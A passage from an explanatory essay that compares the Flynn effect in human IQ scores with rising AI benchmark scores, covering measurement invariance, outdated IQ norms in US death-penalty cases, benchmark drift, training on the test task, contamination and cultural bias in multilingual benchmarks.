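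Wicherts and colleagues found that measurement invariance did not hold between generations. Some subtests showed uniform bias, meaning that people in one generation outscored equally able people in the other by the same amount at every ability level. The comparison therefore lacked scalar invariance, which any comparison of group averages requires. In a sample as large as the Danish one, a test of fit can reject invariance because of differences too small to matter, but the much smaller Dutch samples led to the same conclusion.

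So a 10-point rise in total IQ, for example, doesn't show that general intelligence rose by 10 points, or that one generation was more intelligent than another. Some of the gain may still be real, and an analyst could try to estimate how much from the subtests whose intercepts held steady. Like the RAKIT figure of 7 points, that estimate would depend on those subtests being unbiased.

Flynn later gave a possible example of such a bias in *What Is Intelligence?* (2007). Gains were especially large on Similarities, a Wechsler subtest in which the examiner asks what two things have in common. Someone in 1900, asked about a dog and a rabbit, might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The scoring rule gives full credit for saying that both are mammals. People whose schooling and work taught them to sort the world into abstract classes will give the answer that earns full credit, whether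 or not they reason better in other ways.

### Whether the gains were on the general factor

Many researchers frame the question as whether the gains are in the general factor, which psychologists call *g*. They usually check whether the subtests with the highest *g*-loadings also gained the most. Pietschnig and Voracek list earlier studies that variously found a positive relation, no relation or a negative one.

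Their own meta-analysis found larger gains on tests with low *g*-loadings, but this result depends on how they classified the tests. Following earlier work, they treated crystallised tests as high in *g* and fluid tests as low. Many psychologists consider fluid reasoning the ability closest to *g*, and on that view the same gains would support the opposite conclusion. *To g or Not to g?* avoids this problem by using the loading of each subtest. The gains it reports were not strictly proportional to the loadings, because performance subtests gained more than their loadings predicted and verbal subtests gained less. This agrees with what Wicherts and colleagues found by a stricter method.

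The general factor may also have weakened. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that in Austria, between 2005 and 2018, scores rose while the correlations between different abilities fell. If the same is true elsewhere, a total score now predicts any particular ability less accurately than it used to, whether or not average scores are comparable across generations.

### When scores began to fall

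In several countries the rise has slowed, stopped or reversed. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men born between 1940 and 2000, cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries and a later synthesis that found them in 13 countries on four continents.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) compared brothers in Norwegian conscription records to find out whether the fall came from a change in which families were having children. If less able parents had started having a larger share of the children, national averages would fall, but brothers born ten years apart would still score the same on average. Instead, the differences between brothers reproduced the whole national pattern of rise, turning point and decline. The causes must therefore be environmental, which rules out explanations based on immigration or on who has children. But environmental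 causes include schools no longer teaching skills that earn marks on the test, so the result can't show whether young Norwegians became less able or the test became less suited to them.

In the United States, Dworak and colleagues (2023) examined the scores of almost 400,000 adults who took an online test between 2006 and 2018. Scores fell for matrix reasoning, verbal reasoning, and letter and number series, but rose for mentally rotating three-dimensional shapes. The test-takers were volunteers, so the mix of people may also have changed. *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* repeats a caution from Dworak and colleagues that applies to gains as well as declines: a generation that does better on a standardised measure is not necessarily smarter in practice.

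Abilities can move in opposite directions even within a narrow occupational group. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* followed Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers from 1992 to 2016. Verbal fluency rose by 0.32 IQ points a year, while verbal analogies fell by 0.30. An average of these two subtests would have shown almost no change. The sample included only 204 people and was highly selected, so it doesn't describe Austrians in general.

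### Rival explanations

Researchers have proposed at least a dozen causes. The table shows what the main ones predict, with evidence mostly from Pietschnig and Voracek's review.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How it fares |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | Large gains on taught knowledge, and few before school age | Reasoning gained more than knowledge, and children gained before starting school |
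| Technology | Larger gains where people have more of it | Kenya had substantial gains with little access |
| Smaller families | Gains only where families shrank | Some countries had gains with little change in families |
| Test-taking habits, such as readier guessing | More wrong answers as well as more right ones, and no gain after correcting for this | Habits changed, but substantial gains remain after correction |
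| Hybrid vigour, from parents less closely related to each other | A slow rise as people marry further afield | It could explain about 3 points in 50 years at most |
| Less lead in the blood | The fastest gains after bans on leaded petrol and paint | Scores and lead levels moved together in the United States, but worldwide gains slowed after the 1970s |
| Nutrition and health | Gains that falter in times of hardship | Gains fell from 0.72 points a year between the wars to 0.21 during the Second World War |

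Pietschnig and Voracek did not directly test the nutritional explanation of the wartime slump. They attribute the overall pattern of gains mainly to life history speed, an idea from evolutionary biology that people develop more slowly and have fewer children when life is safe. They attribute the differences between kinds of test to rising prosperity and to social multipliers, in which slightly more able people make one another's surroundings more demanding, which raises ability further.

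The explanations also imply different things about what a score means. If better food raised only general ability, every subtest would gain in proportion to its loading on it, and invariance would hold. A greater willingness to guess would help most on multiple-choice subtests and would shift their intercepts. Since the intercepts did shift, a cause that worked only through general ability cannot fully explain the rise. The rise probably has several causes, and some of them changed how well people handle particular kinds of question without making them more able in general.

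### An old norm and a fixed cut-off

In the United States, how long ago an IQ test was normed can affect whether a state may execute someone. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the Supreme Court held that executing an intellectually disabled person violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment, but it left states to decide how to apply the rule. Alabama exempts people who have an IQ of 70 or below and substantial deficits in adaptive behaviour (roughly, coping with everyday life), if both began before age 18.

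Suppose that a defendant scores 75 on a test whose norms are 25 years old. At 0.3 points a year the corrected score is

75 − 0.3 × 25 = 67.5

which puts the defendant on the other side of the line. Any rate above 0.2 points a year would do the same. The broader average of Trahan and colleagues gives 69.2, but the late rate for crystallised tests, 0.04 a year, gives 74.

Old norms also change how many people score below the legal cutoff of 70, even if the law stays the same. A score of 70 is two standard deviations below the average, so about 2.3 per cent of people should score lower. If the population has gained 7.5 points since the test was normed, and the spread of scores is the same, only about 0.6 per cent will. Roughly three-quarters of the people who should fall below the cutoff would then score above it.

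Psychologists have disagreed about whether expert witnesses should correct IQ scores for the Flynn effect. Hagan and colleagues argued in 2008 that adjusting scores was not standard practice, and in 2010 that experts should not do it in capital cases. Wright, Niland and colleagues (2010), in *Failure to Apply the Flynn Correction in Death Penalty Litigation*, accepted that leaving scores uncorrected might then be standard practice but predicted that it would come to be seen as malpractice. They argued that if the effect is real, the scores need correcting. The *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2022) in a Florida death-penalty case reprints papers from both sides.

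An IQ score describes where a person stands in a population, and an uncorrected score gives the defendant's standing among people of 25 years ago. Leaving it uncorrected assumes a gain of zero, which for most of the century is a worse estimate than 0.3 points a year. The best argument against correction is that 0.3 is a population average, and nobody knows what a particular defendant would have scored on current norms. Gains differ by type of test, age and decade, and they may differ near the bottom of the scale. This uncertainty is a reason to widen the range around the corrected score.

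Courts have not settled how to treat the Flynn effect. In *Ledford v. Warden* (2016), the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that judges may take it into account but need not. The same court later ruled for Joseph Smith, an Alabama prisoner whose case ended at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026).

Smith took five IQ tests between 1979 and 2017 and scored, in order, 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74, as Good Morning America's *Supreme Court narrowly spares intellectually disabled murderer execution* reported. All five scores are above 70, but the examiner who recorded the 72, in 1998, testified that the true figure could be anywhere from 69 to 75. A federal trial judge called it a close case, then considered Smith's adaptive behaviour and found him intellectually disabled. Alabama argued that courts must combine multiple scores, and its suggested methods included taking the average, the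 median or the highest score, which for Smith are 74.6, 74 and 78.

On 21 May 2026 the justices voted five to four to dismiss the case without deciding how courts should weigh multiple scores, so the ruling in Smith's favour stands. Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett joined the three liberal justices in the majority, according to PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*. Justice Sotomayor explained in a concurring opinion that no expert at the trial had combined the scores in any of the ways Alabama now proposed. Her opinion discusses measurement error at length but not the age of the norms.

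Averaging five scores reduces random error but not the error from old norms, which shifts every score in the same direction and needs a separate correction. If Smith's tests had norms that were 16 years old on average (an illustrative figure), subtracting 0.3 points a year would lower his average from 74.6 to 69.8. The Court had come close to this point in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), where it warned that a flawed test may repeatedly give similar results, so that "even a consistent score is not conclusive evidence".

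### From generations of people to generations of models

The parallel with AI is closest when an index combines benchmarks whose scores rise at different speeds. An index that gives more weight to fast-rising benchmarks will show faster progress, just as an IQ test weighted towards fluid reasoning did. The check that Wicherts and colleagues made also applies to AI. If general capability alone drove the improvement between model generations, the score on each benchmark should rise by the amount that its difficulty and slope predict. If a score rises much faster, as scores on Similarities did, the extra gain needs a separate explanation.

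Human test norms do not carry over to AI systems. Chen (2026) complains in *On the universal definition of intelligence* that the media keep judging AI systems by IQ tests and college entrance exams, and mislead the public by ignoring how the systems differ from people. Some words change meaning in such comparisons. Chen's example is memory, which an engineer can add to a machine but not to a person. A test of memory span may indicate something about a child's wider abilities but almost nothing about a computer's. This is a good reason not to give a model an IQ, but it is not a reason to avoid psychologists' methods for checking whether a score means the same thing for two groups.

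The analogy is weaker for the causes of the gains. Dutch conscripts in 1982 did better on Raven's matrices than those of 1952 mostly as a side effect of changes that had nothing to do with the test. AI developers know which benchmarks the public will look at, and they choose training data and set targets accordingly. Some models have even been trained on the test tasks themselves. Failures of invariance should therefore be more common among models than among generations of people, and most severe on the best-known benchmarks. A targeted gain can still be genuine, because a company that works for a year on software engineering may well produce a model that is better at it.

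Models also have no fixed population to average over. The average IQ of Norwegian conscripts describes people who exist whether or not anyone tests them, but companies decide how many models to release, and several may be variants of one base model. If a company released ten more small variants, the average capability of that year's models would fall, even though no existing model had become less capable. An IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 therefore have no natural equivalent among models. Forecasters usually follow the best model at each date instead, but the best score tends to rise as more models are built, even if the typical model is no better.

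AI researchers have one advantage over Flynn, who could not give a modern test to the twenty-year-olds of 1909. A model's parameters do not change over time, so researchers can give a 2023 model the benchmarks of 2026 and see directly how hard the new questions are for it, as long as its developer keeps it available.

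## Checking that scores from different years are comparable

A model released in 2023 and one released in 2026 can share a scale only if each benchmark is equally hard for old and new models of the same ability. This condition fails when there is drift, which means that a question becomes easier or harder over time for test-takers of the same ability. The text of a benchmark rarely changes, so drift comes mainly from changes in how developers train new models.

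### How drift turns into apparent progress

Suppose that a new model with a true capability of 145 takes a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and difficulty of 145.4. (The capability and the drift in this example are illustrative.) Its expected score is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.21 × (145 − 145.4))) = 0.48

Now suppose that developers have started training their models on puzzles laid out in the same way. This practice makes the benchmark 5 points easier for newer models, so its difficulty for them is 140.4, and the same model scores

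P = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.21 × (145 − 140.4))) = 0.72

On the old curve, a score of 72 per cent corresponds to a capability of 150, so an analyst who still uses that curve will overestimate the model's general capability by 5 points.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the best models were improving by 0.55 raw units a year. That is 13 to 16 points on the ECI's scale, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the lower anchor, so 5 points is worth roughly four months of progress. If only one of ten equally informative benchmarks drifts by 5 points, the model's estimated score will be too high by about half a point, but if all ten do, it will be too high by the full 5 points.

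### Links between the years

An analyst looking for drift needs results that connect the periods, from old models on newer benchmarks or newer models on old ones. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) explains that in human testing, psychometricians repeat some questions, called anchors, on each occasion and hold their estimated difficulty constant. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, moved its Open LLM Leaderboard to a harder set of benchmarks, it removed most of the links between the two versions, so their estimates of general ability are not comparable. The paper suggests that BIG-Bench, a collection of varied tasks that is partly comparable across the versions, might connect them.

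Test-takers can also serve as anchors. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) splits a large benchmark into parts, estimates question difficulties separately in each part and then joins the scales, which is possible because every model answered every question. *Growing Pains* keeps a fixed set of anchor questions for each dataset in a collection that expands over time. With 100 of them, it predicts the scores of more than 400 models to within 2 to 3 percentage points on average. However, it fixes the anchor questions' estimated properties, so any drift in those questions would carry over into later estimates.

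A benchmark is a useful link only if models from both periods score well away from zero and the maximum. The steeper a benchmark's slope, the smaller the range of capability over which this holds. The steepest benchmarks, which are also the most precise, therefore stop connecting generations soonest, and the analyst has to chain several together. If a chain has four joins, each with an independent random error of 1.5 points (an illustrative figure), the total error is 3 points. If each join is instead biased by 1 point in the same direction, the total bias is 4 points.

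Some benchmarks can no longer be used to compare older models with current ones. Testers have largely stopped running older question-answering benchmarks such as OpenBookQA, BoolQ and ARC (a science quiz unrelated to ARC-AGI), and the results for the eight most typical of this group include no models released after mid-2024. An analyst can still calculate how well a 2026 model should do on them, but the answer will come from assumptions in the fit, such as that each release improves on the last. Running the old benchmarks on current models would replace these assumptions with evidence, but it might not make the comparison much better, because most of the 2024 models already scored around 90 per cent.

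Many scores are missing even for prominent models and benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 39 major models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but has scores for only 42 per cent of the combinations. Coverage was 77 per cent for MMLU but 21 per cent for SWE-bench Verified, a newer test of software engineering. Scores are missing for late models on early benchmarks and for early models on late ones, which are the results needed to check for drift.

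### Comparing difficulties between periods

The check itself has six steps:

1. Divide the models into periods, and list the benchmarks on which models from both periods have middling scores. Where links are missing, run old models that are still available.
2. Fit the curve to each period separately.
3. Put the two sets of difficulties on one scale and compare them.
4. Set aside any benchmark whose difficulty has moved, relative to the others, by more than its margin of error.
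5. Refit all the years together without those benchmarks.
6. Report the trend before and after, even if it barely changed.

The third step is necessary because each fit has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. If nothing has drifted, the two sets of difficulties will still lie on a straight line:

new difficulty = A × old difficulty + B

Here is an invented example in which the units happen to match (A = 1), so that only the zero differs.

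| Benchmark | Difficulty, old fit | Difficulty, new fit | Change | Change relative to the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 120 | 112 | −8 | 0 |
| Q | 128 | 121 | −7 | +1 |
| R | 134 | 126 | −8 | 0 |
| S | 140 | 131 | −9 | −1 |
| T | 145.4 | 132.4 | −13 | −5 |

The median change of −8 only reflects the new scale's different zero. Benchmark T has become 5 points easier relative to the other benchmarks. If the analyst matched the scales by the average change, −9, T would raise every newer model's score by a point. If the newer models appeared to be 20 points ahead of models two years older with T included, the gap without T would be 19 points, and the trend would fall from 10 points a year to 9.5.

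This method relies on most of the benchmarks being stable. If P, Q, R and S had all become 5 points easier and T had stayed the same, T would appear to have become 5 points harder, and the analyst would throw out the only stable benchmark. Estimates of the real gain in IQ have the same limitation.

A benchmark's estimated difficulty can also change for reasons other than drift. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet and most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve. If they are right, the estimate will fall when stronger models arrive, as if the benchmark had become easier. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its task. A better scaffold raises scores without any change in the model, and Ho and colleagues took many scores from outside sources, which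 generally don't use the same scaffold for different models.

The decision to drop a benchmark also depends partly on what the index is meant to measure. If developers spend two years making models better at programming, coding benchmarks will become easier relative to the rest, and the check will flag them. Removing them would then delete real progress from the index, so the trend should be reported both with and without them.

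A benchmark's average score can hide changes on individual questions. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked successive versions of two models 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3. Over half of the questions were too easy or too hard to show a change. Among the rest, Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 34 per cent and reliably worse on 28 per cent. On the same measure, Qwen 3 did reliably better than Qwen 2.5 on 47 per cent and reliably worse on 39 per cent, while its overall score was 2.8 points higher. Asking each question only once would have missed 42 per cent of the reliable changes.

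Even consecutive versions of one developer's model differ in which questions are hard for them. Analysts can study this only if testers publish each model's result on each question, as *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends. Its analysis of 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions found that many were no longer difficult for models released after June 2024, so those questions could not have served as anchors for later models.

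### Training on the test task

Comparing difficulties cannot reveal drift that affects every benchmark equally, but an experiment can. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports one on models from the period when "training on the test task" was spreading. The paper uses this term for mixing questions and instructions into the main training data, or choosing that data by its effect on benchmark scores. Developers' technical reports began to mention these practices in late 2023. Unlike training on the test data, which researchers agree is wrong, training on the test task doesn't require the model to see the actual questions.

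They took 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further tuning, and divided them at November 2023. The models ranged from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, so the researchers controlled for the computing power used in training:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + L × N + r

A is accuracy, C is computing power, c is the level at which models begin to beat chance, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so L is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power.

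That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model, or trained it a little further, on the same material: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Both leads fell to half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models gained far more from the extra training, and some rose from chance level by more than ten points.

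Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recreated the gap between newer and older models by fine-tuning copies of the older ones. The copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the real newer models had. Giving the copies and the originals the same further training removed the lead again.

Another experiment changed the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag usually have a cloze format, in which the tester takes the answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question, instead of having the model choose from a list. In this format, the newer models had no significant lead. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. On MMLU, which is normally multiple choice, their 7-point lead shrank to less than 1 point in cloze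 form. Newer models had mostly become better at answering multiple-choice questions, and MMLU's format made this look like greater knowledge, which is an example of method bias.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best accuracy at each level of computing power and measured how much area the newer models added. Giving all the models the same fine-tuning cut this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K, a five- to sixfold reduction. The same factor does not apply to the trend of a capability index, because the experiment held computing power constant, while an index also includes progress from using more of it. The models were also small by current standards, although the researchers found similar results for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models.

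### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend letting every AI model practise for a test before comparing the results. They point to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage, but the organisers did not ban such training. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this approach to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model separately for each benchmark.

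After the practice, the benchmarks' rankings of the models were much more similar. The average rank correlation between two benchmarks (Kendall's τ) rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks on average put 76 per cent of pairs of models in the same order before the practice and 88 per cent after it. The correlation rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The share of variance explained by the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmarks that best captures the differences between models, rose from 70 to 86 per cent. Some of what looks like distinct abilities may therefore be uneven preparation, which is a point in favour of a single-number index.

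Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the models predicted text from 2025, written after all of the models were released, so none could have trained on it. For base models, the ranking on this test before fine-tuning agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ of 0.78). Fresh text could be a good anchor for comparing scores between years, because developers can't prepare for documents that don't exist yet. It works less well for instruction-tuned models (τ of 0.51), the kind people mostly use.

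However, a model fine-tuned on 600,000 mathematics problems probably learns some mathematics as well as becoming familiar with the task. If so, equal scores afterwards don't prove that the earlier gap was due only to familiarity. The choice of training material also affects scores. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

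Wang and Heckel's own method teaches the model much less. They give it one question with the answer to teach it the format. The model then practises on the benchmark's questions without their answers, and the training rewards it for agreeing with its own most common response. This can make a model more consistent, but it adds almost no outside knowledge. Versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned for reasoning led the base model by an average of 27 points before this practice, but the lead almost disappeared afterwards. Since the model practises on the test questions, Wang and Heckel also trained on half of a benchmark and tested on the other half, and got nearly identical scores.

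This is better evidence that familiarity can account for a large gap. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's output, kept its advantage. Wang and Heckel take this as a sign of a real improvement in reasoning.

It is hard to give every model in a current capability index equal practice. Many benchmarks no longer come with training material, and some companies do not easily let outsiders fine-tune their models. The largest models that Zhang and colleagues tested had 14 billion parameters. The procedure also measures a different construct, which they call potential. Someone who uses a model without fine-tuning it benefits from whatever practice its developer gave it, so the ordinary score is more relevant to them.

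### Contamination, practice and real gain

Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) point out that a model's score can change because of routine training, deliberate tuning or accidental exposure to the test. When comparing scores from different years, it helps to distinguish between contamination (test questions or close copies of them entering the training data), practice with a test format, and a real gain in the ability the test is meant to measure. The table shows how each should affect a newer model's advantage.

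| Check | Contamination | Practice with a format | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions in the same format | Advantage shrinks | Advantage remains | Advantage remains |
| The same questions in another format | Advantage mostly remains | Advantage shrinks | Advantage remains |
| Equal practice for every model | Advantage may remain | Advantage shrinks | Advantage remains |
| A different kind of test of the same ability | No advantage | Little advantage | Advantage remains |

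No single check is enough. Practice with a format can't easily explain DeepSeek-R1-Distill's lasting lead, but memorised answers could, and ruling that out would take new questions. The cloze experiment counts against contamination as the main explanation for the MMLU gap, because memorised answers should have helped in both formats. However, it can't rule out that a model memorised the questions together with their lettered options.

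Searching the training data is the most direct way to look for contamination, but outsiders can seldom do it. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that most models have no public figures on the overlap between their training data and the tests, and that third parties cannot measure it without access to the data. Searches for matching text also miss paraphrased questions, and a model can be trained on a benchmark indirectly, through datasets that others derived from it, as *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes.

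Some developers now search their training data more thoroughly for test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes checking 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. A check like this can show that the new tasks don't overlap with the test items, but the underlying model may have been trained on those items earlier.

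Practice on benchmark-like material is harder to separate from real gains in capability, because practice can produce real gains. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to choose training documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to the questions (about 0.5), so a search for copied questions would probably find little. A model trained on these documents may learn a lot of science or mathematics, but it learns the parts that the benchmark covers. Whether this counts as progress in general capability depends on how well the model does on tests that weren't used to select the documents.

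### Whether the same ability is rising throughout

The abilities that an index combines may become less correlated over time, even if no single benchmark drifts. Krakauer checked for this with a principal component analysis of four benchmarks, MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The first component explained 92 per cent of the variance in scores among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64 per cent among models released from September 2024 on. Krakauer associates the drop with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and suggests that deep search and broad recall have begun to vary more independently.

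The earlier figure comes from eight models and the later one from only four, so the drop is suggestive at most. The scores of four models can vary in at most three independent directions, so the first component must explain at least a third of the variance whatever the data. Krakauer accepts that four models cannot confirm a second factor. Saturation could also explain the drop. When models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, small chance differences decide their order, and the benchmark's correlations with others weaken even if the underlying abilities remain closely linked.

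A different analysis of the same four benchmarks points the other way. When Krakauer added the models one by one to a single growing sample, the first component stayed above 90 per cent throughout and ended at 93. But shared improvement over time inflates such a figure. Imagine two unrelated skills that both improve because developers work on both. Early models are bad at each and late models are good at each, so across all the years the scores will correlate strongly. If release date explains a share R₁² of the variance on one benchmark and R₂² on the other, and nothing else connects them, then

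correlation = √(R₁² × R₂²)

Krakauer found that a model's release date explained 47 per cent of the variance in scores on GSM8K and 72 per cent on GPQA Diamond. Release date alone would therefore produce a correlation of √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58, between scores on the two benchmarks.

To correct for this, Krakauer subtracted a straight-line time trend from the scores of 19 models on each of five benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond still correlated at 0.47, so models that were unusually good for their date on one tended to be good on the other too. If a single general capability is rising, it produces part of the trend, so the correction may discard some of what the index is meant to measure.

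Comparing models released at about the same time avoids both problems, but Krakauer had only eight models for one such comparison and four for the other. A firmer answer would require a few dozen models from each period, all tested on the same unsaturated benchmarks.

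## Checking which languages and cultures the questions assume

A benchmark written in one language and with one country in mind can favour some AI models over others. Models learn mostly from text that over-represents English and Western subjects, and developers add other languages in different amounts. Two equally capable models can therefore differ in how well they handle Hindi or American law.

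### Coding the questions

An audit starts with a random sample of questions from every subject. At least three people should code each question, preferably people from different countries, because people easily miss their own culture's assumptions.

| What to code | What the coder asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Would the question survive translation? | A pun or a rhyme |
| Place | Does the answer require knowing a particular region? | Which river separates two US states |
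| Institutions | Does it require one country's laws, exams or units? | How many senators can override a veto |
| Cultural knowledge | Does it require particular customs, beliefs or works of art? | What people eat at Thanksgiving |

Coders should mark only what a solver needs to know. A problem about apples that cost two dollars in Ohio mentions the United States, but anyone who can multiply can solve it.

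The analyst then scores every model separately on the culture-dependent and the culture-neutral questions. Suppose that model A beats model B 80 to 76 on the neutral questions but loses 82 to 83 on the others (illustrative figures). A's lead falls from +4 to −1, so the culture-dependent questions favour B by 5 points relative to the neutral ones. This tests a whole group of questions for differential item functioning. It works only if both groups have a similar mix of subjects, since otherwise B may just be better at history than at physics.

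### Global MMLU

In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) took 50 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 2,850 in all, and asked 200 professional and volunteer annotators whether a correct answer depended on knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. At least three annotators read each question, and a culture, region or dialect label counted if half or more of them chose it. A question with any of these labels was classed as "culturally sensitive".

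The annotators found that 792 questions, or 28 per cent, needed regional, cultural or dialect knowledge. More than half of these needed only regional knowledge and about a third only cultural knowledge, while very few needed knowledge of a dialect. North America received 64.5 per cent of the region labels and Europe 20.4 per cent. Western culture received 86.5 per cent of the culture labels, South Asian culture 4 per cent and African culture 1.1 per cent. Of the questions on Western culture, 73.9 per cent required knowledge of the United States.

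| Category | Questions coded | Culturally sensitive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68% |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 35% |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18% |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5% |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 23 | 2% |
| Other | 100 | 64 | 64% |

(The paper also gives a figure of 30 for science, technology and mathematics, but only 23 fits the total of 792.) All 50 questions from Moral Scenarios were culturally sensitive because the instructions require a judgement by US moral standards, and translating the questions into Swahili doesn't change that.

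Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models in each of 42 languages, on the whole sample and on each part. On the neutral part, an average of 3.4 models per language changed rank relative to the whole sample, moving 3.7 places in total. On the sensitive part, the averages were 5.7 models and 7.3 places. Mid-sized models moved most, and the two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rarely moved.

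Some of this contrast is arithmetic. The neutral questions make up 72 per cent of the whole sample, so the two rankings can hardly differ much. The sensitive part is also smaller and therefore noisier. The standard error of a score P on n questions is

√(P(1 − P) / n)

which, for a score of 65 per cent, is 1.7 points with 792 questions and 1.1 points with 2,058. Singh and colleagues report that rankings were still less stable on culturally sensitive questions in a smaller set with 200 of each kind per language, which deals with both of these objections.

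The mix of subjects is harder to correct for. Humanities make up 56 per cent of the sensitive questions, while science, technology and mathematics make up 45 per cent of the neutral ones. A model that is weak at mathematics will therefore rank higher on the sensitive questions without knowing more about any culture. Comparing the two kinds of question within each subject would help, but Moral Scenarios has no neutral questions. It is therefore much clearer where MMLU's questions come from than how their origin affects rankings.

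### Questions from local exams

Deleting the American questions would still leave knowledge of other countries poorly measured. *INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) instead gathers 197,243 multiple-choice questions in 44 languages from exams in 52 countries. The exams, which include school and university exams, professional certifications and driving tests, were already in those languages, so nobody had to translate the questions.

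To save money, they labelled whole exams instead of single questions. On that basis, 34.4 per cent of the questions cover subjects that are the same everywhere, such as physics. Another 18.8 per cent depend on local laws or procedures, 16.4 per cent on culture or history, and 30.4 per cent more loosely on regional context, such as business practices. GPT-4o answered about 77 per cent correctly. Telling it which region a question came from did not help, so it seems to have lacked the local facts.

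INCLUDE is suitable for comparing models within a language but not for comparing languages. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, point out that German questions from a driving test and French questions on other topics differ in difficulty as well as language. The languages share no questions that could serve as anchors.

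### What recent models lose outside English

In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks in every language. In each task, a model has to find information or get something done on a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps. The researchers machine-translated the tasks and the phone's contents into ten languages and counted a task as solved if the model succeeded in any of three attempts.

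The last column of the table converts each loss to ECI points with the formula for θ − b. The conversion is illustrative, because it uses ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 for a test that is not in the ECI.

| Model | English | Average of ten other languages | Loss in percentage points | Loss in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
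| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3 | 51.4 | 11.9 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 | 1.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2 | 50.2 | 12.0 | 2.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 | 3.6 |

If every model lost the same number of ECI points, the fit would rate the benchmark as harder, and the gaps between models would stay the same. But the losses here range from 1.7 to 3.6 points, so judging by this benchmark alone, the choice of language could shift two models by up to 1.9 points relative to each other. Gemma 4 31B beats Gemini 3.1 Pro by 1.1 percentage points in English, though that lead could be due to chance, and trails it by 2 percentage points in the other languages.

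Scores tend to fall more in languages with little text online. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for South-East Asia, Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 87.9 in English to 81.7 in these languages on one measure, and models with downloadable weights fell much further. Model rankings can also depend on the language. On the hard translation tasks in *M-GATE* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 have almost the same average (0.82 and 0.81), but Claude Fable 5 leads by 0.86 to 0.77 in Tigrinya and GPT-5.5 leads by 0.81 to 0.73 in Assamese.

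### Bad translation, missing knowledge or weaker reasoning

A model may do worse in another language because the translation is bad, because it lacks local knowledge, or because it understands and reasons less well in that language.

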